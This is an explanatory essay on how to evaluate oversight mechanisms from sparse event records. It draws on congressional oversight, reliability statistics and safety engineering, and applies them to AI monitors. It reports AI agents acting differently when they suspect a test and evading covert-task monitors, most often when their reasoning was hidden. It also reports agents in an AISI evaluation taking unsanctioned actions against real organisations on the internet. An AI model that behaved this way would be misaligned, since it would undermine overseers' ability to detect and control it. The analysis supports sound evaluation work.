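If people or agents behave well because they expect the mechanism to catch them, the evaluator has no event to sort. Political scientists have argued for decades about one such case, Congress's oversight of American regulatory agencies.

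Scholars who thought federal agencies were largely out of control pointed out that Congress held few oversight hearings, paid little attention to appointments and budgets, and often knew little about the agencies' work. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, replied in 1982 that the same facts would also fit effective congressional control. If Congress punishes agencies that stray, the agencies learn what it wants and seldom need punishing. They describe hearings as a "club behind the door", and the better this threat works, the less often Congress needs to hold them.

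In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) offered another explanation for the lack of visible activity. They distinguished "police patrols", in which Congress monitors agencies itself, from "fire alarms", procedures that alert it to violations that interest groups or constituents care about. They argued that members who want to be re-elected prefer fire alarms. A Congress that relies on them has little to do until somebody complains, but it will be just as quiet if an agency does harm that nobody affected notices.

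Inactivity fitted both theories, so Weingast and Moran looked for a prediction that would separate them. If Congress was in control, an agency's decisions should change when its overseers' preferences changed. They tested this on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), using ratings of senators' voting records by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group. Between 1964 and 1976, higher ratings for members of the FTC's Senate subcommittee were associated with a larger share of cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer protection law.

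After the 1976 election, most of the subcommittee's members were new. Its average rating fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, and that year Congress began holding hearings on the FTC and imposing sanctions. Weingast and Moran saw this as a new subcommittee reversing policies that its predecessor had wanted, though many people saw it as Congress finally catching up with a runaway agency. Their fuller paper, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), tests agency independence against congressional control.

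This is better evidence than a count of hearings, but it isn't conclusive. A change in public opinion could have influenced both the senators and the FTC, and Weingast and Moran admit that evidence from one agency can't answer the general question. The political scientist Terry Moe objected in 1987 that the theory of congressional control was little more than an assertion about the power of rewards and sanctions.

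Ban and Hill, who quote Moe's objection, describe the debate as unresolved. They found that hearings about improper payments led to later declines in such payments at the agencies involved, but that the effect was small compared with the problem. The average improper payment rate across audited programmes was 4.0% in 2005 and 5.9% in 2021. However, they measured what a hearing adds to the constant threat of congressional action, so their result doesn't show how much the threat itself achieves. Feinstein is more optimistic, arguing in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight has a significant effect on agencies.

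The equivalent of the FTC test for an AI agent is to check whether it behaves differently when it expects to be watched. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review that miclchen wrote with an AI model, mentions a report that GLM-5, an open-weight model, misbehaved significantly less when it stated that it might be in a test. This suggests that the expectation of being watched affected its behaviour, although the situations that prompted the remark may have differed in other ways. To credit a mechanism with deterrence, an evaluator needs a comparison like this, preferably one in which the evaluator controls what the agent expects.

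### Nobody looked

In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped reddening of the skin after treatment on a Therac-25. The hospital staff considered the trays that shape the beam, her chemotherapy and her heating pad as possible causes. They also wrote to the manufacturer, AECL, which replied that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff settled on "cause unknown". When AECL replied, it already knew of an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985.

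The hospital's physicist later said the staff had not suspected an overdose because AECL had fitted new safety devices and claimed an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude. The staff reinvestigated the first injury and concluded that the machine had caused it only after a second overdose at the same hospital, about a year later. Their confidence in the safeguard had discouraged a search that might have found its failure, and meanwhile the lack of confirmed accidents seemed to justify trusting it.

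The count can also rise just because people start looking. Ban and Hill found that estimated improper payments tended to rise in the year of a hearing and fall later. They judge from the transcripts that officials were probably measuring errors more thoroughly, not making more of them. An evaluator who introduces a new search should expect a similar pattern and not read the first increase as a decline in safety.

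### A zero from one developer's monitor

OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 how it monitors its internal AI coding agents. According to miclchen's account, the monitor is another AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reviews each session within 30 minutes of the session ending. It reads the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use.

Over five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's work. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, intended for behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own aims. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports the same figures, but both accounts come from OpenAI's disclosure.

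The zero shows that the monitor assigned no conversation to its highest level. Concluding that no agent schemed requires assuming that the monitor would have detected scheming. If it had a one-in-ten chance of catching each scheming conversation and five occurred, it would miss all five about 59% of the time. If it had no chance of catching them, a zero across tens of millions of trajectories would be no evidence that scheming was absent. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't confidently quantify how often the monitor misses such behaviour in real traffic.

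The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported, as well as others they hadn't. This is some evidence that it can detect concerning behaviour, but employees are likely to report the conspicuous cases. And since no conversation reached the highest level, we can't tell from their reports how well the monitor detects behaviour that belongs there. The monitor also had a perfect score in an exercise where an agent tried to slip sabotage into OpenAI's code, though OpenAI called the task unrealistically easy in many ways.

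Results from another company suggest why an easy test isn't enough. In Anthropic's tests of covert side tasks, also summarised by miclchen, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the hidden task in its written reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for earlier models. It evaded detection in 18% of attempts with extended thinking and in 46% when its scratchpad was fully hidden. These figures come from a different model and monitor, so they can't be used as OpenAI's missing rate, but they show that how well a monitor detects a covert task can depend heavily on whether it can read the agent's reasoning.

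The monitor also didn't cover all of the internal coding traffic. The uncovered share was less than 0.1%, but 0.1% of tens of millions of trajectories would still be tens of thousands. This traffic came mainly from bespoke or local setups, so it wasn't a random sample, and its agents may have behaved differently.

The five months contain no known activation opportunity for the staff who would have to respond to a highest-severity alert. The moderate alerts did go to human reviewers, which is evidence that this part of the process worked. The reviewers' ability to respond correctly to a case of scheming remains "not exercised".

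### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found much more in a much smaller record. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents built on seven models try to solve a security challenge in them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet directed at real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions and has so far found no resulting real-world harm.

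On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The team found a run in which an agent had targeted a public software project, and stopped all the evaluation runs within an hour of the alert. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scanning and expert reading of the transcripts. This brought the total to ten suspicious runs, while an evaluator who had counted only the alert would have recorded one.

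The behaviour had begun on 25 July, up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI had no monitoring for watching this evaluation as it ran, and its general monitoring detected the problem only after agents had acted. If the activation condition required someone to stop such actions before they reached outsiders, these were missed opportunities. In the most serious case, a human maintainer of the software project refused the agent's malicious code. AISI can't take credit for that refusal. It says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

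The result of 10 out of 122 does not establish a general rate of 8%. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some runs had a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible by permitted means, though agents also misbehaved in runs with adequate instructions. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and the other two came from a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and material that earlier agents had left behind.

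For similar reasons, AISI's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's count of zero. OpenAI's agents were mostly doing ordinary coding work, and its highest severity level was for scheming, whereas AISI counted any action outside the limits of the test. The OpenAI record also predates the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that AISI refers to. AISI's 122 runs contained the events it was counting, and people read the transcripts to find them. OpenAI's tens of millions of trajectories may have contained no scheming, or scheming that the monitor didn't recognise.

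AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. Until it finishes, the right entry for those evaluations is "undeterminable", even if nobody reported an incident at the time.

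## Calculating what a given number of events supports

Team A's evaluator has finished searching and found no fraudulent requests among the year's 20,000 payments. This result puts an upper limit on how often people attempt the fraud, but only fraudulent requests could put a limit on how often the reviewer would miss it.

How often fraudulent requests arrive and how often the reviewer misses them are easy to confuse, because a team's losses depend on both. Suppose one team receives a fraudulent request once in thirty years and its reviewer misses every one. Another receives ten a year and its reviewer misses one in 300. If every missed fraud causes a loss, both teams lose money about once in thirty years, and each has a 97% chance of getting through a given year without a loss. If a gang then sends each team ten requests in a week, the first team loses money ten times and the second probably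 not at all. A count of losses can only limit the product of these two rates, so the evaluator has to estimate them separately.

### How often the mechanism fails

As before, let *f* be the probability of failure on demand and *n* the number of activation opportunities. If the opportunities are independent, the mechanism handles all of them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The evaluator looks for the value of *f* at which such a perfect run would have only a 5% chance, and treats anything higher as implausible:

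(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper limit. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Opportunities, all handled | 95% upper limit on failure | 99% upper limit on failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | No limit |
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 7.5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 1.5% |
| 4,603 | 0.065% | Just under 0.1% |

Team A's reviewer is in the top row, so the evaluator can't even rule out that the reviewer misses every fraud. The first few successes don't rule out much either. A reviewer who misses one fraud in four has about a 6% chance of catching ten in a row.

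When the mechanism has missed some events, the evaluator sets the upper limit at the value of *f* that gives a 5% chance of that many misses or fewer. In the later year imagined above, the reviewer missed one of four forged requests, which is a miss rate of 25% with an upper limit of 75%. If the request that nobody could check was also forged, the miss rate is 40% and the upper limit is 81%.

The last row of the table matches a real case. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes plans to test the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when its sensors show an unsafe condition. The target failure probability was 1 in 1,000, which was fairly modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simpler shutdown system without software. The software was to handle 5,000 simulated demands without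 a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence.

Littlewood and Wright were mainly interested in what should happen after a failure. One proposal was to fix the fault and run the same test again from the beginning. This ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes, so even a system that nobody repaired would eventually pass if the testers kept starting again. Under Littlewood and Wright's alternative, the repaired system must handle another 5,635 demands without failing if the failure came on the 1,000th demand, but only another 2,033 if it came on the last demand of the first test. An evaluator who keeps rerunning a monitor's test until it passes should count the earlier failures in the same way.

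Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating the limit as the failure probability itself. If we are 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, there is still a 1% chance that it fails more often, possibly much more often.

### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what they believe about *f* before seeing the record. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *n* opportunities with *r* failures, the parameters become *a* + *r* and *b* + *n* − *r*. If there have been no opportunities, *n* and *r* are both 0 and the prior is unchanged.

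Three hypothetical evaluators assess A's reviewer. The first treats every value of *f* as equally likely (*a* = *b* = 1), the second trusts the reviewer (*a* = 1, *b* = 99), and the third distrusts the reviewer (*a* = 9, *b* = 1).

| Evaluator | Estimate before the year | After A's year, with no opportunities | After ten successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 50% | 50% | 8.3% |
| Trusting | 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
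| Distrustful | 90% | 90% | 45% |

The trusting evaluator could truthfully report an estimated failure probability of 1% "after a year of operation and 20,000 payments", but that figure comes entirely from the evaluator's prior, not from anything observed during the year. The hit rate of 0.5 that a standard correction gave A's reviewer earlier also comes from a prior, because the amounts the correction adds to the counts act as one.

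No neutral prior avoids the problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different "noninformative" priors, meant to express ignorance, can give conflicting estimates when the event hasn't yet occurred. After ten successes, for example, the uniform prior in the table gives an estimate of 8.3%, while another common choice (*a* = *b* = 0.5) gives 4.5%. An evaluator who reports a Bayesian estimate should therefore print the prior next to it. If there have been no opportunities, leaving the estimate out is simpler.

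### How often the event occurs

The evaluator can use the same reasoning to estimate the frequency of the event, with exposure in place of opportunities. Suppose each of *N* payments has a small probability *q* of involving a fraudulent request. The probability of seeing none is (1 − *q*)ᴺ, which is very close to e^(−*Nq*). This equals 0.05 when *Nq* is 2.996, so the 95% upper limit on *q* is about 3/*N*.

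Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read about an operation with no complications or who have not yet had a disaster themselves. They credit the statistician Hanley and apply the rule when *N* is above 30. When *N* is 10, the rule gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

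With no fraudulent requests in 20,000 payments, the limit is 3 in 20,000, or 3 a year. Other units give almost the same yearly limit. None of the 60 change requests was fraudulent, so at most about 5% of such requests are, which is again 3 a year. The unit matters when next year will be different. If team A doubles its payments but keeps the same suppliers, the limit per payment gives a maximum of 6 frauds, but the limit per supplier still gives 3. The evaluator should choose the unit that seems to determine how often the event happens. For this fraud, the number of suppliers is probably a better guess than the number of payments.

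If each fraud would cost $250,000 and nothing else would stop it, 3 frauds a year would cost $750,000. This is an upper limit on the long-run annual average, and the true figure could be far lower. At an average of 0.7 frauds a year, or roughly $175,000, about half of all years would have no frauds. Whether a reviewer is worth the money also depends on the reviewer's cost and miss rate.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using the upper limit in later calculations as a precaution can backfire, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". It could backfire, for instance, when a manager compares several risks that have not happened yet. The risk with the shortest record has the highest upper limit per year, so the manager would spend the most on whatever the team had watched for the least time.

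The limit also assumes that the evaluator would have discovered any fraud that occurred. If only half of such frauds would have been discovered, the limit of 3 a year covers only the discovered ones, and the limit for all frauds is 6 a year, or $1.5 million. In general, the evaluator divides the limit by the probability of discovery. At 10% the limit is 30 frauds a year, and at zero there is no limit. A's evaluator confirmed all 60 changes with the suppliers, so could have missed few frauds that reached the supplier records, but could still have missed a forged request that a clerk deleted without telling anyone.

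### What the formulas assume

Both calculations treat events as independent, but frauds may come in campaigns, with one gang sending several requests once it has found a target. In that case, the year without fraud supports an upper limit of 3 campaigns a year, or 12 requests if each campaign brings four.

Fifty-nine forged letters made from one template are not 59 independent opportunities to test the mechanism. A reviewer who spots the flaw in the template will catch them all, and the evaluator will learn little about whether the reviewer would catch other forgeries. Even slight correlation between successive outcomes can significantly change what an assessor may claim, according to earlier work by Salako and Zhao that Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

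The calculation also assumes that the future will resemble the past. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment, and may vary considerably between users. If fraudsters start cloning suppliers' voices, a reviewer's successes against forged letters no longer support the same limit. A quiet year also predicts little about the next one if the team has just published a list of its suppliers.

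The evaluator must also have recorded the outcomes in enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It finds that an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to use the log cautiously, if failures are logged without being marked as false alarms or misses.

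In their invented example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. The probability of failure on demand is based only on the decisions that called for an intervention. It is therefore higher than 0.004%, the share of misses among all decisions, because most decisions presumably concern safe manoeuvres. If only 20 called for an intervention, the monitor missed 10% of them. The log has to record the correct answer for each decision as well as the monitor's own, and after an intervention someone has to work out what would have happened without it.

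### Mechanisms that decay while idle

A mechanism that worked in January may not work in December. The person who receives the alerts may have left, or someone may have revoked the credential that the shutdown command needs. If the mechanism is idle, nobody notices until the next test or the next real event.

Engineers model this with a constant rate λ of undetected faults. At a time *t* after the last test, the probability that the mechanism has a hidden fault is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). For small values this is nearly λ*t*, so over a test interval *T* it climbs from 0 to about λ*T* and averages λ*T*/2. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, use this approximation for λ*T* below 0.1. For longer intervals, averaging the exact expression from 0 to *T* gives

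average probability of failure on demand = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*))/(λ*T*)

The table uses an invented rate of 0.02 faults a year, or one every fifty years.

| Years between tests | Approximate average, λ*T*/2 | Exact average | Just before the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 20% | 17.6% | 33% |
| 50 | 50% | 36.8% | 63% |
| 100 | 100% | 56.8% | 86% |

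The formulas assume that each test finds all faults and that someone repairs them. Real tests miss some faults, which accumulate, as a valve example in HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* illustrates. HSE also advises keeping the demand rate multiplied by the test interval far below 1, so that tests find faults before a real demand occurs.

Past successes become weaker evidence over time because a fault may have disabled the mechanism since it was last tested. Suppose a shutdown authority handles 59 test events in a row and then goes untested for five years, with a 9.5% chance that a fault disables it during that time. The upper limit on its chance of failure was 5% right after the tests, and it rises to about 14% by the end of the five years.

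λ is harder to estimate. Green and Bell give an example with 750 identical devices over ten years and 14 dangerous failures, which is enough to estimate a rate, but a company usually has only one shutdown procedure. If five yearly tests have found no faults, the rule of three gives an upper limit for λ of 3 in 5 years, or 0.6 a year. With yearly tests, a mechanism that developed faults at that rate would have an average failure probability of 25%. The 1% figure in the table's first row therefore depends on knowing that faults are rare, which five clean tests cannot establish.

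### Very high reliability

The number of successes an evaluator needs is inversely proportional to the failure probability they want to show. Showing a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 successes with no failures, and showing one below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Some systems require reliability so high that no feasible test could demonstrate it.

In 1993, two papers made this argument about safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini considered a common requirement for airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. That may sound excessive, but they note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure. They then asked what an observer with no prior opinion could conclude from a program that had run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another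 *t* hours is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To conclude that it has an even chance of surviving another billion hours, an observer would need to have watched it run for a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) worked from a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met it would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

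They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, removing the first six faults reduced the failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to find. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it reduces the failure probability by less.

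However, Butler and Finelli found that the test can be short if a system rarely receives inputs in use and testers can run each one quickly. With one input a month in operation and a tenth of a second per test, testing even their extreme requirement would take 16 days. They doubted that this would help with the real-time systems they studied, which handle many inputs a second. They also noted that judging whether an answer is right may take longer than producing it. A monitor that reads an agent's log might be a better candidate, since a computer can feed it thousands of test cases in a day, but a human reviewer works too slowly to be one.

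Nearly twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought their basic message still held. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt now lay in whether the test equipment and the judgement of each outcome could be trusted. If the program that scores 3 million test cases wrongly passes one failure in a hundred thousand, the clean result supports less than it seems to. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for.

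One way around the problem is to require less reliability from each mechanism and combine several. The 1993 paper cites a British nuclear guideline under which assessors never assumed that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to add separate safeguards. Two mechanisms that each miss 1% of frauds would together miss only 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Similarly, a forgery that fools a human reviewer may well fool an AI monitor too.

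Another reply is to use evidence from outside the test, such as what an assessor may know about how a system was designed or how similar ones have performed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) accepts that road tests alone would take an infeasible number of miles, but argues that earlier studies had left out such prior knowledge. Strigini co-wrote the paper, so it is more an attempt to work within the 1993 argument than a rebuttal of it.

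Their method is conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, instead of choosing a complete prior. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the assessor reports the result from the one least favourable to the system.

Suppose that good evidence makes an assessor 80% confident that a monitor's failure probability is at most 1%, and the assessor wants to claim that it is at most 5%. In the worst prior that fits, the 80% sits exactly at 1% and the other 20% just above 5%. After *n* successes, the odds in favour of the claim are

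(0.8 × 0.99ⁿ) : (0.2 × 0.95ⁿ)

The claim reaches 95% confidence after 38 successes, compared with the 59 needed without prior knowledge. With no opportunities, this method also returns only the 80% confidence the assessor put in. If the assessor claims a failure rate of at most 1% instead of 5%, the worst prior puts the remaining 20% of the probability just above 1%, where a run of successes is almost as likely as at 1%. No amount of testing then raises the guaranteed confidence above 80%.

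Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe the method's caution as relative, because the least favourable prior depends on the claim, the statistical model and the assessor's observations. A prior that is cautious for one claim may therefore not be cautious for another.

Much also depends on whether the assessor has good grounds for the 80%. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of strong beliefs based on a good development method. If the method has produced ten successful systems out of ten and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the probability that the next one succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%. That might be enough to support a modest claim about a monitor, but not nearly enough to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

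## Creating events to test the mechanism

Every limit on a mechanism's failure rate in the last section depended on activation opportunities, and team A had none that year. An evaluator can create opportunities by inserting test events instead of waiting for real fraud. The evaluator can use the results to calculate a limit on how often the mechanism fails, but not on how often real events occur, because the evaluator chose how many events to insert.

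Inserting test events takes little effort when the mechanism is technical, such as a monitoring program. An organisational mechanism, such as the authority to shut an agent down, relies on people, rotas and telephone numbers, so a company may manage only two or three tests a year. Testing either kind requires much the same design decisions, starting with where to insert the event.

### Where the event enters

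An inserted event should enter where a real one would. Forged requests reach team A by email. If the evaluator types a test request straight into the reviewer's queue, it skips the mail filter, the clerk and the software that creates the queue entry. A success then shows that the reviewer can handle a forgery in the queue, but not that forgeries get there. But if the evaluator sends the test by email, the filter may stop it before the reviewer sees it. The evaluator could start most tests at the queue and a few at the mailbox, as long as the two kinds are counted separately.

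The event also has to give the mechanism the same kind of input a real one would. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes an alert in an AI agent system that was supposed to warn of a complete failure of the language model. The alert searched for specific text that the monitored program had never written, but it passed its test because the test supplied that text. A better test would have disconnected the model and left the system to produce its own evidence. In another of Wu's examples, a test of a size limit used an input too small to reach the limit, so it passed without running the code it was meant to test.

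### How much of the path the test covers

Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, distinguishes the existence of a protection function from its demonstrated availability. The paper's main example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, whose beams carry enough energy to damage the machine. Various subsystems give permission for the beam to run, and if one withdraws a required permission, an interlock signals the machine to send the beam safely into a dump. Even if engineers designed this protection correctly, it may be unavailable because of a hidden fault, a disabled channel, a wrong setting or unfinished maintenance.

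A functional test checks that an input produces the right logical response, such as a request to dump the beam. An end-to-end test also checks that the final action follows. Sakharov argues that testing the parts separately isn't enough, because mismatched timing or a faulty connection may appear only when the whole sequence runs. Several monitors at the collider may also depend on the same dumping equipment, so every monitor could pass its own test while that equipment remains untested. This part of the paper sets out principles and doesn't count the faults that such tests have found.

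At team A, the path ends when the agent makes its next payment using the old bank details. The evaluator should check which account the agent pays, because the word "rejected" in a log doesn't prove that the old details stayed in force. For a shutdown authority, the path runs from the alert to the person on call, then to the credentials and the command, and ends when every copy of the agent has stopped. The evaluator times the whole path and compares the result with the limit in the activation condition.

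A test result also applies only to the configuration that the evaluator tested. Sakharov notes that a change to software, cabling or settings can invalidate an earlier result, and that repairing a component doesn't necessarily restore the whole function. Someone may have left a temporary bypass in place. If team A moves its agent to new payment software, the evaluator needs to test again whether a rejection blocks the change.

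Some parts are hard to test. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives reasons why proof tests miss faults. A test might destroy the component, as with canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, or expose workers to another hazard. Some components can't go through the usual test while the plant is running, and some kinds of failure can't be tested directly. In other cases the test method is inadequate, for instance because it doesn't check each of several redundant channels.

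Engineers call the share of faults that a test can reveal its coverage. Take the invented rate of 0.02 hidden faults a year from the last section, and suppose that a yearly test can reveal 70% of them, while only a full test every ten years can reveal the rest. With the same approximation as before, the average probability of failure on demand is

0.7 × 0.02 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 0.02 × 10/2 = 3.7%

If the yearly test revealed every fault, the average would be 1%. Running the partial test every month would only reduce the 3.7% to about 3.1%, because most of it comes from faults that the partial test can't reveal. A company that wants to improve on 3.7% should run the full test more often, or extend the partial one to cover more faults.

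In this example the full test eventually finds every fault. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009), a handbook widely used in the Norwegian petroleum industry, has a separate category for faults that functional tests don't reveal, called "test independent failures". The method counts them as a contribution to the loss of safety separate from the probability of failure on demand. Hauge and colleagues also warn that uncritical calculation can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic figures.

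Organisations probably have failures of this kind too. In a shutdown drill, everyone knows the agent will be running again within the hour. If a manager would overrule a real shutdown because it would cost a day's revenue, more drills won't reveal it. The evaluator could instead check whether the written authority lets the person on call act without the manager's consent, and what happened the last time someone stopped a profitable system.

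### Whether staff know about the test

An announced test shows whether staff can respond when they are ready. It is a reasonable first test, particularly of a procedure that nobody has used. But an on-call engineer who hears about a shutdown drill the day before may check their password, find that it has expired, and renew it. The drill then succeeds because the engineer has already fixed the fault it should have found. A failure in an announced test is more informative than a success, since the mechanism failed even with everyone prepared.

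An unannounced test also shows whether anyone reads the alert on an ordinary day. However, staff who think the alert is real may freeze accounts or call the police, and after a few such tests they may dismiss a real event as another drill. One compromise is to tell staff that a test will happen within the next three months, without giving the date. A controller who knows the date can stop the test if a real event happens during it, or if someone is about to do something harmful.

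A model that monitors an agent might recognise artificial cases and treat them differently even if the test is unannounced, just as the agent might behave better when it suspects a test. If the inserted events share an unusual feature, such as a supplier name that appears nowhere else, the evaluator should also run some genuine cases with that feature. If the monitor flags those too, it has probably learned to recognise the tests.

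### Keeping the test from causing harm

In the safest design, nothing bad happens even if every safeguard fails. Team A's evaluator could create a test supplier and send a forged request to change its bank details to an account that team A owns. If the reviewer approves the change and the agent pays a small invoice, the money returns to team A, so the evaluator can let the event run through to payment. With a real supplier and an outside account, the evaluator would have to intervene before the money left, and the last part of the process would go untested.

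A weaker version of the hazard can serve the same purpose. Sakharov explains that operators at the collider may be able to mask some protections while they run a low-intensity beam that can't damage the equipment, but the protections must be effective before the beam becomes dangerous. An evaluator could first try a shutdown procedure on an agent that has access only to copies of files.

A test may do more damage than its evaluator expects. In September 2008, during tests of the collider's electrical power, a fault developed into an arc that caused extensive damage and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The helium flow was much larger than in the worst credible incident considered in an earlier risk analysis. During a security test, AISI's agents acted against real organisations, which their evaluators had not intended. The evaluator should therefore be able to stop the test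 without relying on the mechanism being tested.

### Keeping test records out of the operating record

Suppose team A's evaluator inserts 12 forged requests in a year and nobody records that they were tests. The next analyst will count them as 12 attempted frauds of $250,000 each, and might conclude that team A should expect to lose $3 million a year without a reviewer, although no fraudster has ever contacted the company.

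To prevent this, the evaluator can keep a list of every inserted event's identifier where neither the staff nor the mechanism can see it. Analysts can use the list to remove those events from counts of real fraud. Removing events by identifier is better than removing them by a visible feature. If the software ignores every request from the evaluator's test address, for example, a fraudster who discovers the address can use it too. After the test, the evaluator also needs to delete the test supplier and confirm that no false bank details remain.

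Test records can get into the operating record by accident, as happened in the system where Wu found the useless alert.

### An observer that missed its own faults

Wu, an independent researcher, built an "observer" that reads what an AI agent system delivers to its user and looks for internal errors that the system has turned into fluent but false content. For example, the system had once written an analysis of a "platform crisis" based on error pages. In an earlier study of the same system, Wu found that people reading its output as users had discovered about 70% of its silent failures, while thousands of automated tests kept passing.

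The observer applies five fixed rules, which Wu derived from past incidents. If a rule detects something, a language model judges the text and must quote its evidence exactly. The program discards any quotation it can't find in the text. Wu added this safeguard after the observer read only the first part of a long document and reported that the document was incomplete.

To validate the rules, Wu ran six historical failures through them, and the rules caught all six. Wu then disabled the observer's rule for each case, and each failure went undetected. This shows that the detections depended on those rules. Wu had good reason to check, having once discovered that 67 other checks in the system had been executing empty strings for months.

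The rules also correctly passed four legitimate outputs, but they missed all four failures of kinds they did not cover. Six successes out of six would normally give an upper limit of 39% on the failure probability, but even that weak limit doesn't apply to future failures, because Wu wrote the rules with past incidents in mind. The observer's scope is also limited, since 16 of the 24 incidents Wu labelled left no text for it to read.

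Wu then fixed the conditions for putting the observer into service before reading the data from its trial. In the trial, or "shadow" mode, its verdicts affected nothing. In live mode they would lower quality scores and alert a person. The change required three things:

- Wu had fixed any recurring false alarm.
- The observer had either made at least one confirmed catch or gone through a clean period.
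- Quiet days cost almost nothing to run.

Wu also promised not to present a quiet period as a success.

The trial lasted 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July 2026, and the observer issued no verdicts. It qualified for live mode through the clean period, so it entered service without having caught a real failure in the trial. The live period produced 12 days of usable records and again no verdicts. As promised, Wu reported the observer's precision, the share of its verdicts that are correct, as undefined. By 5 October, 56 more live records had been added, still without a verdict. Wu writes that the rules for analysing the live period were final before it opened, but dates them 31 July, five days after the first live day. Wu also writes that the rules were fixed before he read the data, which fits the dates better.

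Meanwhile, the observer had ten faults of its own. One came from its tests, which ran on the production machine without a separate directory. They added invented failures to the production history about three times a day for about two months. Wu discovered the false records when collecting evidence for the decision to go live. In a similar fault, preview runs saved their results as if they were real.

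Two other faults would have kept the observer from having any effect. The program that launched it never loaded the file containing the switch for live mode, so turning the switch on would have changed nothing. Wu noticed this by checking the switch before using it. On the first live day, the system added the observer's verdicts only after preparing the material for scoring. Its reports listed the verdicts as affecting the scores, but the scores were the same as in shadow mode. An audit that day found the mistake.

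The sabotage tests couldn't have revealed either fault, because they ran offline and tested only the rules. An evaluator could have found both by sending one of the six old failures through the live system and checking whether the score fell. This would also have tested the language model, which runs only when a rule detects something and so didn't run during the 12 live days. Wu worked with an AI model, Claude, to develop the observer, label the incidents and draft the paper, and acknowledges that the same pair built and judged the observer. Nobody has yet reported a replication on another system.

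### Drills that test the records

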